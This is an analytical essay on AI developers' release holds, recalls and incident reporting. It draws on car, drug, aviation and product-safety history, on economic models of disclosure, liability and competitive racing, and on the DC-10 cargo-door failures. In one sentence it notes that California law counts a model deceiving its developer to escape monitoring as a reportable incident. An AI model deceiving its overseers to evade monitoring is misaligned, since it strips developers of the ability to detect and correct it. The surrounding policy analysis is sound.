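# Voluntary and Mandatory Release Holds and Incident Reporting for AI Developers

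## Holds, recalls and reports: who decides, and under what law

A release hold is a decision to delay or withhold a finished or nearly finished product because of safety concerns. A recall removes or corrects a product that people already use. Incident reporting means telling an authority about accidents, defects and close calls. In most dangerous industries, manufacturers at first decided all of this themselves, and legislators later made much of it mandatory, often after people had died. Companies that build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, still decide much of it themselves. People disagree about whether the public can rely on these companies' judgement without legal requirements, and older industries offer decades of evidence on the question.

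A manufacturer must decide whether to release a product, whether to withdraw or correct it, and whether to tell anyone what went wrong. The law may leave some of these decisions to the manufacturer and dictate others. For example, an American carmaker doesn't need anyone's permission to sell a new model, but it must tell the government when it finds a safety defect.

### From free choice to legal duty

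Who decides whether to release a product depends on the industry. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. No law required the hold and no regulator could have ordered it. Carmakers have somewhat less freedom. Under the US Congress' *Public Law 89-563* (1966), the founding federal law on car safety, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, but if they don't hold back a vehicle that falls short, a court can forbid its sale. Drug companies have the least freedom. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already on the market in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), delayed the sale against the company's wishes by repeatedly asking for better safety data, until news came that the drug caused severe birth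 defects.

Recalls also range from voluntary to mandatory. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (1974), the federal regulator of household goods, wrote to a lawyer about a manufacturer that had found one of its products could seriously injure users. The manufacturer had run its own recall and removed or corrected 62% of the dangerous units before the Commission opened in May 1973. Firestone's tyre recall of August 2000 was less clearly voluntary. The House Committee on Commerce, in *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000), reported that claims about treads peeling off had been arriving in large numbers since 1996, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator, had opened a formal investigation in May 2000, three months before the recall. If a manufacturer does not act, the decision passes to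 the state. Under the current US Code, once the Secretary of Transportation decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, the Secretary must order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix it.

Ford and Firestone had already run limited recalls in the Middle East, Venezuela, Malaysia and Thailand, but NHTSA received no data about Ford's foreign recalls, and no American law yet required manufacturers to report them. Carmakers had less discretion over warning American buyers. The 1966 law required a carmaker to warn them only of defects that it had judged, in good faith, to affect safety, but the Secretary could overrule that judgement after hearing the company and direct it to send the warning. The US Code requires makers of household goods to "immediately inform the Commission" of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

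The middle cases, where a company acts while a regulator could order it to, are the hardest to learn from. A voluntary recall is one that the manufacturer starts itself, whether or not a regulator could have ordered it, so any count of voluntary recalls includes both those made from conscience and those made in anticipation of an order. Firestone acted largely in anticipation of an order, and when NHTSA encouraged it to include tyres from its other plants, it agreed only to examine and replace those case by case. The household-goods recall is better evidence that a company will act without being forced to, although that manufacturer also had lawsuits from injured customers to fear.

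### Products that need permission first

Aircraft and higher-risk medical devices need a regulator's permission, generally called premarket approval, before they can reach the market. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the FDA must authorise a pacemaker before surgeons can routinely implant it.

In these sectors, a manufacturer's own hold adds to one the law already imposes. A pacemaker company that delays a device over a doubtful battery is adding its own check to a review the regulator would have done anyway. If the company wrongly decides to go ahead, the regulator has a chance to catch the mistake. A good safety record in aviation or medical devices therefore reflects both checks, and cannot show how well the manufacturer's would work alone. Regulators don't have to approve cars or most household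 goods before they are sold. For a few years the Consumer Product Safety Commission at least had the power to require companies to notify it of new products, but Congress repealed that power in August 1981, according to a note in the US Code.

How far do general-purpose AI models face anything similar?

No US federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The state laws that now cover frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, require them to publish policies and report incidents, but not to get approval.

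The European Union's AI Act is closer to the EU's rules for recalls. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes a set amount of training computation, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. It can release the model without waiting for an answer. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so developers are in roughly the same position as carmakers.

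China comes closest to requiring official approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, and officials have in practice treated the filing as a condition of launch. However, much of the scrutiny concerns unlawful content, and the rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the Chinese public.

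### When reporting became compulsory

American manufacturers came under reporting duties one sector at a time, over about twenty years.

| Sector | Law or rule | Manufacturer's new duty | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | Report experience with approved new drugs to the FDA | Thalidomide |
| Cars | Public Law 89-563, 9 September 1966 | Warn buyers of safety defects and send the government copies | Rising road deaths and Senate hearings on car safety |
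| Aviation | FAA rule, in force 30 November 1970 | Report listed failures within 24 hours | The FAA's wish for early notice, so that it could order repairs |
| Consumer products | Consumer Product Safety Act, 27 October 1972, in force 60 days later | Inform the Commission of hazardous defects at once | A national commission's findings in 1970 on injuries in the home |
| Medical devices | FDA rule, in force December 1984 | Report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | A 1976 law, passed after injuries from the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, gave the FDA the power |
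| Cars (extended) | TREAD Act, 1 November 2000; detailed rule, 10 July 2002 | Report injury claims, foreign recalls and other early signs of defects | Firestone tyres |

Cars appear twice because the first reporting duty was narrow. Carmakers had to pass on to the regulator what they told dealers and buyers, so a company that told them nothing had little to report. The US Congress' *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000) targeted the information that companies had been keeping to themselves, and NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put the new duties into effect. The House committee also found that NHTSA had made poor use of the complaints it did hold, including data from a large insurer, a problem that a reporting duty does not fix.

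Between those two laws, Congress in effect tested a voluntary promise. In 1969 the Senate voted to make carmakers repair safety defects free of charge. Negotiators from the two houses then dropped the clause in exchange for the industry's assurance that it would pay for such repairs anyway. A Senate committee reviewed the results in 1973, in a report now filed with the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974). The committee wrote that the industry had generally kept its word, with two notable exceptions in 18 months. In November 1971 NHTSA declared that the heaters of Chevrolet Corvairs built from 1960 to 1968 leaked poisonous fumes into the cabin, and the manufacturer left 680,000 owners to pay $150 to $200 each. A year later Volkswagen refused to pay for faulty windscreen wipers in a recall of about 3.7 million cars.

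Only 7.6% of the Corvair owners responded to the warning. In recalls where the manufacturer paid, about 75% of notified owners brought the car in. The comparison exaggerates the effect of price, since the Corvairs were old and nobody could assure their owners that the repair would last, but age alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The Corvair repairs would have cost the manufacturer between $100 million and $136 million if every owner had brought the car in. Manufacturers kept the promise of free repair in ordinary cases but not in two very large ones, where the public most needed it. Congress made free repair a legal duty in the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*.

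Aviation is the exception in the table because the FAA cited no particular disaster for its reporting rule, adopted in February 1970. Some commenters proposed that manufacturers report problems only after solving them, and another wanted closer liaison instead of regulation. The agency answered that it needed the earliest possible notice to take mandatory action, such as issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or stop flying an aircraft type. It did postpone the start date more than once, from April to the end of November. *Reporting Requirements for Manufacturers; Failures, Malfunctions, and Defects; Extension of Effective Date* (1970) records that the FAA first delayed the rule because a manufacturers' association asked for at least 90 more days.

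### Thresholds and near misses

A duty to report needs a reporting threshold, a legal definition of how serious an event must be before the duty applies. The FAA's first attempt shows how hard a threshold is to write. Manufacturers were to report any failure that "could result in a hazard to flight" within 24 hours of discovering or hearing of it. Critics pointed out that the failure of a single rivet could do that, so manufacturers would have to report everything. The FAA agreed that this would defeat the rule's purpose. In November 1970 it substituted a list of 13 occurrences, among them engine failures, fires caused by faulty equipment, and the loss of more than one electrical generating system.

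The final rule also changed the start of the 24-hour period to the moment the manufacturer determines that a reportable failure has occurred. The FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (1970), a guidance note issued a month later, said that a company could report sooner but "need not report until he has determined that a deficiency does exist". This was sensible, since unconfirmed reports would have been of no value to the agency. But it also means that a company that investigates slowly can lawfully report late. The 1966 car law, with its test of good faith, had the same weakness. Making reports compulsory shifts the manufacturer's judgement to an earlier decision about what it has found, which is harder for outsiders to see.

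Thresholds also determine whether near misses count, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes three stages. A hazard is a flaw in the system, a situation arises when that flaw meets the outside world, and an incident follows, which is either a near miss or a harm event. The aviation rule applies early in this sequence. Manufacturers must report a defect in parts they have already shipped if they determine that it could cause one of the listed occurrences, even if every aircraft has so far landed safely.

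AI law mostly sets a higher threshold for reporting. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed laws on it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The EU's "serious incident" covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. This definition essentially requires that the harm has happened, so it would exclude a model that came within one step of shutting down a power grid. California's SB 53 is broader in one respect, since it counts certain cases of a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, even if no one is harmed.

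Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise legislators to decide what a threshold is for before setting it. Counting harm is enough for compensating victims, but near misses also matter if the aim is to prevent future accidents. They are usually more common than disasters, and regulators can learn from them before anyone dies.

### How AI models differ

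Recalls of physical goods are slow and incomplete. The recalls above reached 62% of one product's dangerous units and, at best, about three quarters of notified car owners, and Volkswagen had names for only 220,000 of the owners it needed to reach. When a developer hosts an AI model, running it on its own computers while customers use it over the internet, it can switch the model off or restore an earlier version for everyone within minutes. This makes mistakes easier to correct than in any industry in the table, provided that the developer notices them and is willing to lose the service. Hosting also makes restricted release practical, because the developer can give a system to selected users, watch what they do with it, and close their access if something goes wrong.

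By contrast, a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer. People download copies, pass them on, and alter them, sometimes to strip out the safety training. The developer can delete its own file and release a better version, but it cannot reach the copies or list who holds them, and a regulator's recall order would face the same obstacle. Anything a recall would do in another industry therefore has to be done by a hold before release.

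A model can also cause harm before it is released. The FAA's guidance excused manufacturers from reporting a defect as long as every affected product was still inside their own quality control, where they could readily retrieve it. That makes sense for a turbine blade still at the factory, but a model under test may be running programs and may have internet access, so it can damage other people's systems before its developer has decided whether to sell it. Employees may use it inside the company for months before the public hears of it. If a thief copies the weights, the result is much the same as publication. A release hold prevents none of this, and neither would an approval requirement that applied only at the point of sale.

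## What economic theory predicts about silence, testing and delay

A company can report only the dangers it knows about. It may investigate slowly, as the FAA's 1970 rule allowed, or choose not to investigate. Economists have modelled when a profit-seeking firm will pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and whether it will then tell anyone or delay the sale. The models mostly leave out conscience and professional pride, so they are best read as predictions of what a firm would do if it cared only about money.

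### Why silence does not always give a firm away

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) sets out the main model of testing and disclosure. Many firms each sell a different product, which does its buyer some expected harm, h. At first, firms and buyers don't know h for any particular product, but they know how it varies across products and therefore its average, E(h). A firm can learn its own product's h by paying for testing, at a cost, k, that differs from firm to firm. If the result is favorable, the firm can prove it to buyers, for example by having an independent body vouch for the tests. Buyers subtract the harm they expect from the value they place on the product, so the firm's profit falls as that expected harm rises.

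Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that has tested must publish h, good or bad. If a firm publishes nothing, buyers conclude that it has not tested, and they expect the average harm.

Under voluntary disclosure, a silent firm may not have tested, or it may have tested and disliked the result. Buyers cannot tell which. They therefore expect a harm of E(h|N), where N stands for non-disclosure:

E(h|N) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ E(h|N))

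Here q is the probability that a silent firm has not tested, and the last term is the average harm among firms that tested and hid the result. Those firms' products are worse than average, so E(h|N) is higher than E(h). A silent firm therefore loses some sales, but fewer than it would lose by disclosing a very bad result. A firm discloses only if h is below E(h|N), meaning its product is less harmful than buyers would assume if it stayed silent.

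The economist Sanford Grossman reached an earlier and more hopeful result in 1981. In his model, every firm knows the quality of its own product. If some firms stay silent and buyers assume that each is average for the silent group, the best firm in that group can earn more by proving that its product is better. Once it does, the average of the remaining group drops, which gives the next-best firm a reason to speak, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked fully in practice, buyers would assume that any silent firm had the worst product, and they would hardly need a disclosure law.

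In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the unraveling stops partway because firms that have not tested also stay silent, which lowers the average harm among silent firms. Firms with bad results can hide among the untested ones. The untested firms would like to prove that they have no results, but a private auditor has no good way to confirm that a company does not know something. A government has a better chance because it can compel testimony under oath and demand documents. A disclosure duty depends on those powers, because without them a firm with bad results could claim that it never tested.

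Food labelling seems to follow this pattern. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which buyers cannot observe quality, cites research showing that sellers with good nutritional figures published them voluntarily, while those with bad figures often did not. Buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) found that even a small fraction of customers who assume every product is safe reduces a firm's incentive to disclose.

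Outsiders know that the large AI developers test their models, which should make silence from these companies more revealing than silence from a seller that may not have tested its product. But they do not know which of many possible tests a developer ran, so silence about any particular danger is still ambiguous. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies have a marketing reason to publish results on what their models can do, yet only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published tests of whether their safety measures work. The other companies may have had poor results or may never have run the tests, and customers cannot tell which.

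### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

This example simplifies the model, which allows any level of harm, to two outcomes. A product is equally likely to cause no harm (h = 0) or harm of 0.8, so the average is 0.4. A firm's profit is (1 − x)²/4 when buyers expect harm x. It earns 0.25 if buyers think the product is harmless, 0.09 if they expect the average harm, and 0.01 if they know the harm is 0.8.

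If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests will earn either 0.25 or 0.01 with equal probability, an average of 0.13. Without a test, it earns 0.09. Learning h is therefore worth 0.04, so the firm will test only if testing costs no more than that.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all firms have tested. Of every four firms, two have not tested, one has good news and publishes it, and one has bad news and stays silent. Buyers expect a silent firm's harm to be the average across the three silent firms, which is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, and each silent firm earns about 0.054.

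| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure, half of firms tested |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| Profit after a good result | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Profit after a bad result | 0.01 | 0.054 |
| Value of testing to the firm | 0.04 | 0.098 |

The right to withhold a bad result more than doubles a test's value to the firm, partly because a bad result does less damage and partly because an untested firm does worse when buyers suspect it of hiding something. If the test costs 0.07, a firm will pay for it when disclosure is voluntary but skip it when disclosure is mandatory, which leaves the firm with no result to disclose.

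Society would be better off if that test were done. Polinsky and Shavell show that, with this kind of demand and mandatory disclosure, the information is worth twice as much to society as to the firm, because the firm cannot capture all the benefit its buyers get from better information. Here, the value to society is 0.08.

More testing does not necessarily make people better off if firms hide the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell give two numerical examples with opposite results. When one product in five is of the more harmful kind, welfare is 0.79 under a duty to disclose and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure. When three in four are, no firm tests under the duty, and welfare is slightly higher under voluntary disclosure, at 0.163 compared with 0.15. That entire advantage comes from good news that buyers would not otherwise have heard, since firms that find something bad still don't disclose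 it. This is a weak argument for leaving disclosure voluntary if the aim is to prevent disasters rather than to help shoppers choose.

A better response is to require testing as well as reporting. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could fully control how much firms test, making them disclose the results would have no drawback. Governments can't do this because they don't know enough about the products. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Legislators would know even less about which tests to require for AI models.

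Mandatory disclosure probably discourages testing less in AI than in the economic model, at least for some dangers. Developers have to measure what their models can do in order to sell them, and a high score at finding software flaws also shows that a model could help attackers, so developers learn of that danger at almost no extra cost. The theory applies fully to tests that serve only to find a danger, such as a laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen. Such a trial is expensive, and a developer that must publish the result has less reason to run it.

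### When the firm must pay for the harm

Everything so far assumes that firms don't pay for the harm their products do. Under strict liability, a firm must compensate victims however careful it was. Buyers then have no reason to care about h, because they know the firm will compensate them for any loss, so they buy the same amount whether or not it publishes h. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent in this case. The firm still has a reason to test, because h is now one of its own costs and it needs to know h to set the right price. If testing shows that h is high, the firm charges more, even if it doesn't publish the result.

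A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law expects, does not have this effect. Firms take the required care and pay nothing, so those with bad results are as tempted to hide them as before. The equivalence under strict liability also fails if users can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals. A strictly liable firm would then want to publish even bad news so that users take the precaution.

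Strict liability could make regulation unnecessary by making a firm's losses match society's and letting the firm decide what precautions to take, but this works only if victims sue and the firm can pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists these two conditions among four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules. The other two are administrative cost and whether firms or officials know more about the danger. Liability has the advantage where firms know more, because officials who write rules without understanding a product will forbid the wrong things. It also costs nothing to administer when no accident happens. Regulation does better where the harm could exceed what the firm owns, or where victims may never work out who hurt them.

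### A release hold in numbers

The same reasoning applies to a release hold. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that holding back an AI model would cost its developer $200 million in delayed sales and cost society the same amount. Releasing the model carries a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and a hold would remove that risk completely. The developer is strictly liable but can lose at most the $10 billion it owns.

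The developer compares $200 million with 1% of $10 billion, which is $100 million, and releases. Society compares $200 million with 1% of $50 billion, which is $500 million, and would hold. The developer would hold only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 2%, while society would want a hold at anything above 0.4%. Between those two figures, a developer that follows its own interest releases a product that should have been held, even if it is neither reckless nor mistaken about the odds.

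Limited assets cause the entire gap here, since a developer that could pay the full $50 billion would hold the release. Economists call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". The gap widens further if the developer might escape liability. If victims had only an even chance of proving which model was responsible, the developer's expected loss would fall to $50 million. Courts have barely begun to hear such claims against AI developers, so the real chance is unknown.

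At a 1% risk, the developer in the example prefers to hold only if it has more than $20 billion at stake. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers whether real AI companies could pay a bill of that size, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but smaller start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to pay by raising more money from investors, unless the disaster scared the investors off. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. The analysis uses finances from 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion, so the answer may have changed for the fastest-growing companies. Insurance does not yet cover the shortfall, because existing policies almost always exclude events such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

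Buyers can push a firm to make its product safer without help from the courts, but only against harm that they bear themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on top of an AI provider's model and bear the costs when it misbehaves. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally strengthens that reason. This seems right for a model that gives a shop's customers the wrong refund. The incentive does much less to protect people who never dealt with the developer or its customers, such as the residents of a city whose power grid fails, because the model's price doesn't reflect what they would have paid to avoid the blackout.

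*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer whose algorithm may harm third parties. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone, release it to a limited number of users to learn about its risks, or withdraw it. It considers only the part of the harm that it would bear itself. When the expected harm is small, the developer makes the same choice that society would, and when the harm is large enough to hurt the developer too, it withdraws the algorithm voluntarily. Between these levels, it releases an algorithm that society would hold back. The developer will sometimes restrict a release without any law requiring it to, and the paper cites Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. But it still gives more people access than society would choose.

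They also point out that even when developers can pay for all the harm they cause, they may honestly think their products safer than the rest of society does. In the example above, a developer that could pay the entire $50 billion but put the chance of disaster at 0.3% would expect to lose $150 million, and would release the product. The threat of damages does little to deter a developer that thinks harm is so unlikely. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best policy is for a regulator to require limited testing of products with very uncertain risks, and then to approve or withdraw them based on the results.

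That conclusion is less secure than the diagnosis, because the model measures social welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator were wrong rather than the developer, compulsory testing and approval would hold back useful products without any benefit. The three economists accept that damages work well where developers know much more than officials and the two broadly agree about the risks. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), a companion to the paper above, reached the more cautious position that combining regulation with liability is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and lawsuits deter too little.

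### Competition

A developer with rivals risks losing its market, as well as delaying sales, when it holds a release. A developer that can pay for all the harm and shares society's view of the odds would hold at a cost of $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $500 million. If holding also brings a one in ten chance of losing a $5 billion market to a competitor, its expected cost rises to $700 million, and the developer releases. Society would still prefer the hold, because it loses little if customers switch suppliers. Competition can therefore lead to a release that society would not want, even under perfect liability. The hold also achieves less if the competitor is about to release something equally dangerous.

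*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

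The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose that one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. On the other side, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, so that se/μ = 1/n, which gives

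s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case μ = 1, in which the full range of skill matters exactly as much as the full range of corner-cutting.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
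|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in every row. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Surprisingly, disaster is also more likely when capabilities are public, because a leader with a close runner-up cuts its precautions to stay in front. Teams that know nothing about capabilities have less idea what they would gain by cutting theirs.

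The race model fits AI well in some ways. There are few leading developers, precautions take time and computing power, and published test scores show roughly who is ahead. The assumption of a single finish line fits badly, because AI companies release one model after another and several of them sell at the same time. A company that holds a model for two months may lose customers and later win them back. The pressure to cut corners is therefore weaker than in the race model, unless one company can build a system so powerful that the others never catch up. The race model also treats safety purely as a handicap, although business customers will pay for some of it. It is too optimistic in assuming that a disaster wipes out every team's payoff, which gives each team a selfish reason to prevent one. A company whose product mainly hurts strangers has less to fear.

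Teams in the 2013 model also choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, a disaster becomes possible, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms with equal capability pause near the safety threshold without a government order. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist. Self-interest can therefore produce a hold, but only if the firms believe their own survival is at risk, and the prospect of a disaster that left the rival in business would restrain them less.

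Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes a mutual pause harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because firms in the newer model can respond to cheating by speeding up again, so seeing each other's progress helps them maintain the pause. AI companies behave more like this, since they watch each other's releases and adjust. On balance, the newer model is the better guide to whether developers should disclose what they have built internally, and it favours disclosure.

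*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies passing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. If they race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. These are scenario figures chosen to illustrate the mechanism, not estimates, and several inputs come from forecasters at the AI Futures Project. The model is more informative about the difference between one company slowing down and all three doing so. If only one slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 for dropping its promise to pause on its own. The paper also applies the model to the White House accord that six leading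 AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from going faster as it did before signing.

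## Aircraft makers' own fixes: what accident investigations found

The economic models predict that a company will sometimes keep a dangerous product in use because stopping would cost more than it expects to lose by continuing. Aviation is a good industry in which to compare that prediction with what companies have done, because crash investigators can spend years on a single case and read memos, maintenance logs and letters to regulators that outsiders rarely see.

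An aircraft maker that finds a fault in a type already in service usually writes a service bulletin, which recommends an inspection or a modification. If the regulator considers the fault a danger, it can issue a binding airworthiness directive. Many directives order airlines to do what a bulletin already describes. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), an airline that neglects bulletins can expect a reprimand from the FAA, but the agency will ground one that flouts a directive. Most airlines still act quickly on a bulletin marked "alert", which signals a threat to safe flight. Directives are also publicised more widely. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*, a 1976 American television programme, said the FAA announced them through the press and foreign embassies so that every country flying the type would hear of the problem.

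### The DC-10 cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was a wide-body airliner that entered service in August 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches in flight. An electric motor drove the latches closed. A ground worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch and shut a small vent door. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were meant to jam, leaving the handle out and the vent door open. The open vent door would then prevent the aircraft from building up a dangerous pressure.

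A DC-10 door blew off during certification tests in 1970, and the FAA ordered a correction, according to Time's *Nation*. By June 1972 airlines had sent McDonnell Douglas more than 100 reports of difficulty closing the door. In May 1972, after three airlines reported failures of the latch motors, the company issued a bulletin recommending thicker wiring. The bulletin described the problem as flight delays, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* (1973). The board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. American Airlines was not required to change the wiring and had not yet done so on the aircraft it flew out of Detroit on 12 June 1972.

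The worker who closed the rear door that evening had to force the handle shut with his knee. Tests later showed that about 120 pounds of force would stow the handle without engaging the pins, and would bend the mechanism enough to switch off the warning light in the cockpit. The door burst off near Windsor, Ontario, at 11,750 feet. The cabin floor partly collapsed into the hold and damaged the control cables that ran through it. The pilots steered with the engines and landed safely. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

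On 6 July the NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA. One was to modify the door so that nobody could physically stow the handle and close the vent door unless the pins had engaged. The other was to add relief vents between the cabin and the hold, so that the floor would be more likely to survive if a door came off anyway. The FAA replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make two of the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours, but that complete venting might not be feasible.

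By then the FAA had already given up its strongest tool, an airworthiness directive. Its staff had written one for the door, but the agency accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to run its own campaign using service bulletins. John Shaffer, then head of the FAA, had settled this by telephone with the president of the company's Douglas division. In a 1975 documentary, part of which The MacNeil/Lehrer Report rebroadcast, Shaffer said that they had known the problem and how to fix it, and had expected to finish every aircraft by that Friday evening.

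| Bulletin | Date | What it recommended | When the FAA made it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52-27 | 30 May 1972 | Thicker wiring for the latch motors | March 1974 |
| A52-35 | 19 June 1972 | A small window for checking the locking pins, with instructions beside it | March 1974 |
| 52-37 | 3 July 1972 | A support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle shut | March 1974 |
| 52-49 | 25 October 1973 | A redesigned "closed loop" lock | March 1974, for completion by 1 July |

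The campaign took far longer than Shaffer expected. McDonnell Douglas did not give the support-plate bulletin alert status, although the plate was its fix for the exact failure at Windsor. According to Time's 1974 article *SCANDALS*, Shaffer maintained that a bulletin was as effective as a directive, but a House subcommittee found that several aircraft still lacked the modifications eight months later.

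McDonnell Douglas never officially explained why it opposed the directive. *Time* suggested that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. The FAA later pointed to competition between Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas in a wide-body market that many thought too small for all three. Both explanations fit the prediction that competition makes a company less willing to admit a danger, but neither comes from the company's own records.

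Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the DC-10 subcontractor Convair, wrote to his manager that doors would inevitably come open over the next 20 years and that he expected this "to usually result in the loss of the airplane". He thought the bulletins were inadequate and the floor would remain a weakness even if they worked. Convair's senior managers took no action, reasoning that McDonnell Douglas must already know.

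On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Orly airport in Paris for London. At about 11,000 feet its rear cargo door came off. The floor above held rows of occupied seats, a heavier load than on the American Airlines aircraft, and it collapsed and cut the control cables. The aircraft hit a forest 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

Investigators recovered the door and found that it had no support plate, although McDonnell Douglas's records stated that the company had fitted one and three inspectors had signed for the work. The aircraft had still been on the assembly line when the bulletin came out. The president of the Douglas division conceded that nobody had finished the work, and he could not explain the signatures. Someone had apparently started it, since the lock tube had been roughly bevelled for the modification. The locking pins and the warning switch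 were also out of adjustment.

### Whether a binding order would have helped

The French commission of inquiry found that all these risks had been evident since Windsor, and that nobody had taken effective action. It advised regulators to use airworthiness directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

Within days of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines by telegram to make the three 1972 modifications before flying any DC-10 again. The NTSB dates the telegram to 6 March, while the final version of the order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), gives 7 March. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) described the order as the FAA's first mandatory action on the door and noted that it still fell short of what the NTSB had recommended in 1972. The closed-loop lock, which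 McDonnell Douglas had been offering to airlines for four months before the crash, would meet that recommendation, and the FAA made it compulsory on 22 March. A second directive required five more modifications to the doors, and in 1975 a third required stronger cabin floors on the DC-10 and on the wide-bodies of Lockheed, Boeing and Airbus.

*Designed for Disaster* takes roughly the view that a directive in 1972 would have saved 346 lives. The FAA considers this unclear, because the aircraft's records already showed the work as done. An airline ordered to fit the plate would have checked the records, found the signatures and reported that it had complied.

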